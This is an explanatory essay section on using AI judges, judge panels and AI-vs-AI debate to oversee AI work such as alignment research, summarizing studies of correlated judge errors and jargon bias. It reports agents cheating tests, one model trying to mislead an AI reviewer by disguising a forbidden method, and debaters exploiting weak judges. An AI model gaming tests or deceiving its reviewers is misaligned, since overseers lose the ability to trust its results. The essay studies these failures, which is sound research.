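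## Using AI judges to oversee AI

Liu and colleagues read their model's answers and discovered that it was inventing policies. Reading would not be enough if the text were a long argument, based on hundreds of experiments, that a new AI system is safe. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves, often with the help of AI. The difficulty of checking the work also makes an AI judge's mistakes hard to spot.

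A judge's preference for technical vocabulary does limited damage when something else tests the work. If a judge picks code because its comments sound expert, running the code can still show that it doesn't work. If it picks a research proposal for its terminology, someone can run the experiment and see whether the results are useful, though nobody will learn what the rejected proposal would have found. But when a judge scores an argument that a model will behave well after release, no safe test beforehand can settle the question, so the judge's score may be the last check.

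### Why errors could survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps produce an "overall safety assessment" of the next, which estimates how likely the new agents are to be secretly pursuing their own aims. The researchers argue that such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it.

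The argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. Scientists often correct bad judgments when later results come in, as physicists did when they gave up the aether, the medium once thought to carry light. Alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because they might have to deploy a dangerous system to find out that an assessment was wrong.

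Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more work than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that no reviewer can follow.

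Agents that share training data, or that developers trained against the same reward model, are also likely to make the same mistakes, which matters when someone combines their results. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 50% before any research, and that each of ten papers, taken alone, triples the odds that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.002%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers provide no evidence either way if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

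Rewarding vocabulary could produce both kinds of failure, though vocabulary is not part of their argument. If reviewers gave extra credit for certain terms, training would favour flawed work that used them. If one AI judge with that preference had approved all ten papers, its preference would be another weakness the papers shared.

The argument describes what could happen but includes no estimate of how often. Its examples from current models are errors that someone caught. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

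### Success on failures that benchmarks can measure

AI agents have done well at alignment research when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents tested each method by training a model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leading method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

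The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

This is strong evidence that agents can do useful alignment work, but it does not refute Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks could measure them, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The gains also depended on having several measures, and they did not generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark. A judge's score for a safety argument is also a single measure, often with no second one to compare it with.

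In one of their side experiments, two extra agents also had to satisfy a judge. They could use a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In conversations with an AI auditor, the more novel method then did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The researchers could see this because they had trained and tested the models. If they had only been choosing between proposals, as in TASTE, they might have had only the higher novelty score to go on.

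Monitoring found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of these the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its method. One agent planned to get a forbidden method approved by describing training data modelled on a sycophancy test as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but the count includes only attempts that the monitor recognised.

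Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a position between these two papers. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. On this view, the success of Chen and colleagues should extend to claims that an experiment can test, such as whether a training method reduces deception on new scenarios. It gives much less reason to expect success in judging whether those scenarios are good evidence about a far more capable model.

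### Panels that make the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts one judge might ask nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. The task was natural language inference, with 100 human labels for each example and the most common one as the right answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

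effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On examples from MultiNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

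The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

Some of these shared errors may reflect a different reading of the task. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, perhaps because the models use that label more broadly than the annotators did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across two different kinds of judge, but could not tell whether they came from shared training, unstated conventions in the human grades or overly literal reading. The labels in *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues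 (2025), and tests like it are meant to be less open to interpretation. Kohli found a similar result on the original RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

*SLMJury* (2026) found that juries of smaller models were barely more accurate than a single judge. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. When the judges debated their verdicts, the jury was less accurate than its strongest member.

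AI judges can also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled a judge's, the higher the judge tended to mark it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

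*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple explanation that doesn't require a preference for wording. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct when another model gives it. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, replacing the judges on an old panel with better models could make them less independent of one another. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to judgments of open-ended arguments.

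Malik and colleagues found a related preference in reward models. They compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from the same family, slightly higher than reward models built on other bases did. The preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. It could come from familiar vocabulary, but also from layout, tone or content.

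Using a reward model from another family might avoid this favouritism, but it can make training less effective. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Tulu model that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Decent reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching data raised the average to about 60. Three reward models built on Llama did better on the reward model benchmark but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

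None of these studies tested whether judges share a preference for jargon. If they do, adding more judges to a panel will not remove it, just as a jury of safety judges does not remove a shared preference for apologies. A developer therefore has to measure how each judge responds to jargon and cannot assume that the effects will cancel out because the judges come from different companies.

### Debate between AIs

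In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than inventing a convincing one. For instance, a debater could point out that its opponent called a model "robust" without describing any test under new conditions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate:

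| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with. The people began below chance partly because the researchers had balanced those with true and false beliefs about each topic, so some of their improvement could be a drift back towards 50%. However, another group began at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading a debate, a similar gain, though not statistically significant. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve.

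An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller benefit. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges do not always have the advantage they had in the newer study. In this earlier experiment, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

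Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate, which helps to separate persuasive arguments from correct ones. The instructions gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges with a false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven with different models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Diversity helped, although some judges may have kept their false beliefs because they were following their instructions.

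*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they believed, but that arguing the opposite side could lead them to write more elaborate arguments that were rated higher in quality. A judge that scored argument quality might therefore prefer the side the debater thought was wrong.

Nobody varied the debaters' vocabulary in these experiments. In principle, debate could weaken a preference for jargon because the judge compares two texts:

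difference in score = (s1 − s2) + λ(v1 − v2)

If training leads both debaters to use equally technical language, the judge gives both about the same bonus for favoured vocabulary, so the better argument wins. But the judge would then have to follow two dense arguments instead of one, which a person might find harder.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training with AI feedback. In its experiments, one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, and the first replies before the judge decides. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which training with a weak judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a safety argument based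 on debate needs both a trustworthy reward signal and an answer to *obfuscated arguments*, whose complexity keeps the judge from finding the flaw.

### People and technical language

Replacing AI judges with people might not solve the problem, because people can also be swayed by technical language. General readers preferred plain wording in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but an earlier psychology study found a different effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with and without a statement about the brain that added nothing to the logic. Non-experts and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not.

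The design resembles the earlier two-by-two audit, and it found the same worrying interaction among non-experts, with the brain statement helping bad explanations much more than good ones. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) repeated the effect with students, but there the added neuroscience raised ratings of good and bad explanations alike. Irrelevant neuroscience was also more appealing than irrelevant information from other sciences, so a general respect for science does not fully explain the effect.

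Vocabulary may not be the cause either. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that neuroscience jargon and simpler references to the brain made explanations about equally appealing. People seem to have responded to the idea that the brain was involved, whatever words expressed it. This could also explain why the results differ from those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who mostly reworded answers instead of adding a new kind of explanation. A safety argument could similarly appeal to readers by mentioning a model's internal representations in everyday words, even if those representations had no bearing on its conclusion.

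The experts' resistance is encouraging, but the irrelevant material in that study came from their own field, and a specialist in one area of AI safety may be a novice in another. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) offers a hint about which human judgments to trust. People who judged debates tended to be more accurate when they explained their choice by physical or concrete evidence, though the sample was small. Confidence was also associated with accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. Judgments made after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when the person reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments met that standard.

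### Safeguards and their costs

A developer could have a model restate every argument in plain words before a judge scores it. This would help a judge like the one in the invented audit, which was better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones when they were written in plain words than in jargon. It would not help a judge whose errors come from the ideas in a text, like the readers who were impressed by any mention of the brain.

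Reber and colleagues paid roughly a tenth of a cent to rewrite each film review, and restating longer research arguments would still be cheap. By comparison, Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate ten minutes of an expert's time costs $25. The bigger problem, as in any rewording test, is that the rewriter may change the content. It may even repair the faulty step that the judge was supposed to find. Scoring both versions is therefore safer than discarding the original. If the scores are far apart, a person can read both texts to check whether the rewriter lost something or the judge was rewarding the terminology.

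A judge that checks claims one by one has less opportunity to reward general fluency, as MoReBench's specific criteria showed in the chess academy case. But a judge that checked only individual facts would miss the fault in the technical release argument from the first section, where the test result may be true but the inference from it is wrong. The judge therefore has to check each inference as well.

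Judging whether an inference holds can be as difficult as judging the whole argument. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a task is useful only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and say that nobody yet knows how far this is true of alignment research. Errors also add up. A judge that is right about each step 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 steps of an argument right only 36% of the time. The method needs at least one verdict per step, and someone has to check that the list of steps is complete.

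Publishing a judge's sensitivity to wording would help others decide how much to trust small differences between its scores, though it would not correct the scores themselves. Some evidence suggests that such figures are useful, since sensitivity to rewording predicted worse training results in the audit by Zang and colleagues. For panels, Kohli recommends reporting the number of effective votes and treating results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. An audit like the invented one needs only 160 texts, and most of the work is the experts' writing and checking of them. The result applies only to that version of the judge, with that rubric and that kind of text. Publishing it could also help people exploit the judge, which is a reason to give the size of the effect without listing the words that cause it.

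Researchers can check a judge's scores against the results of finished research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. A judge could score each proposal without seeing the results, once in its original wording and once in plain words, and researchers could compare how well the two sets of scores predicted the results. Each new model would need more recent projects, because its training data would include the results of the old ones.
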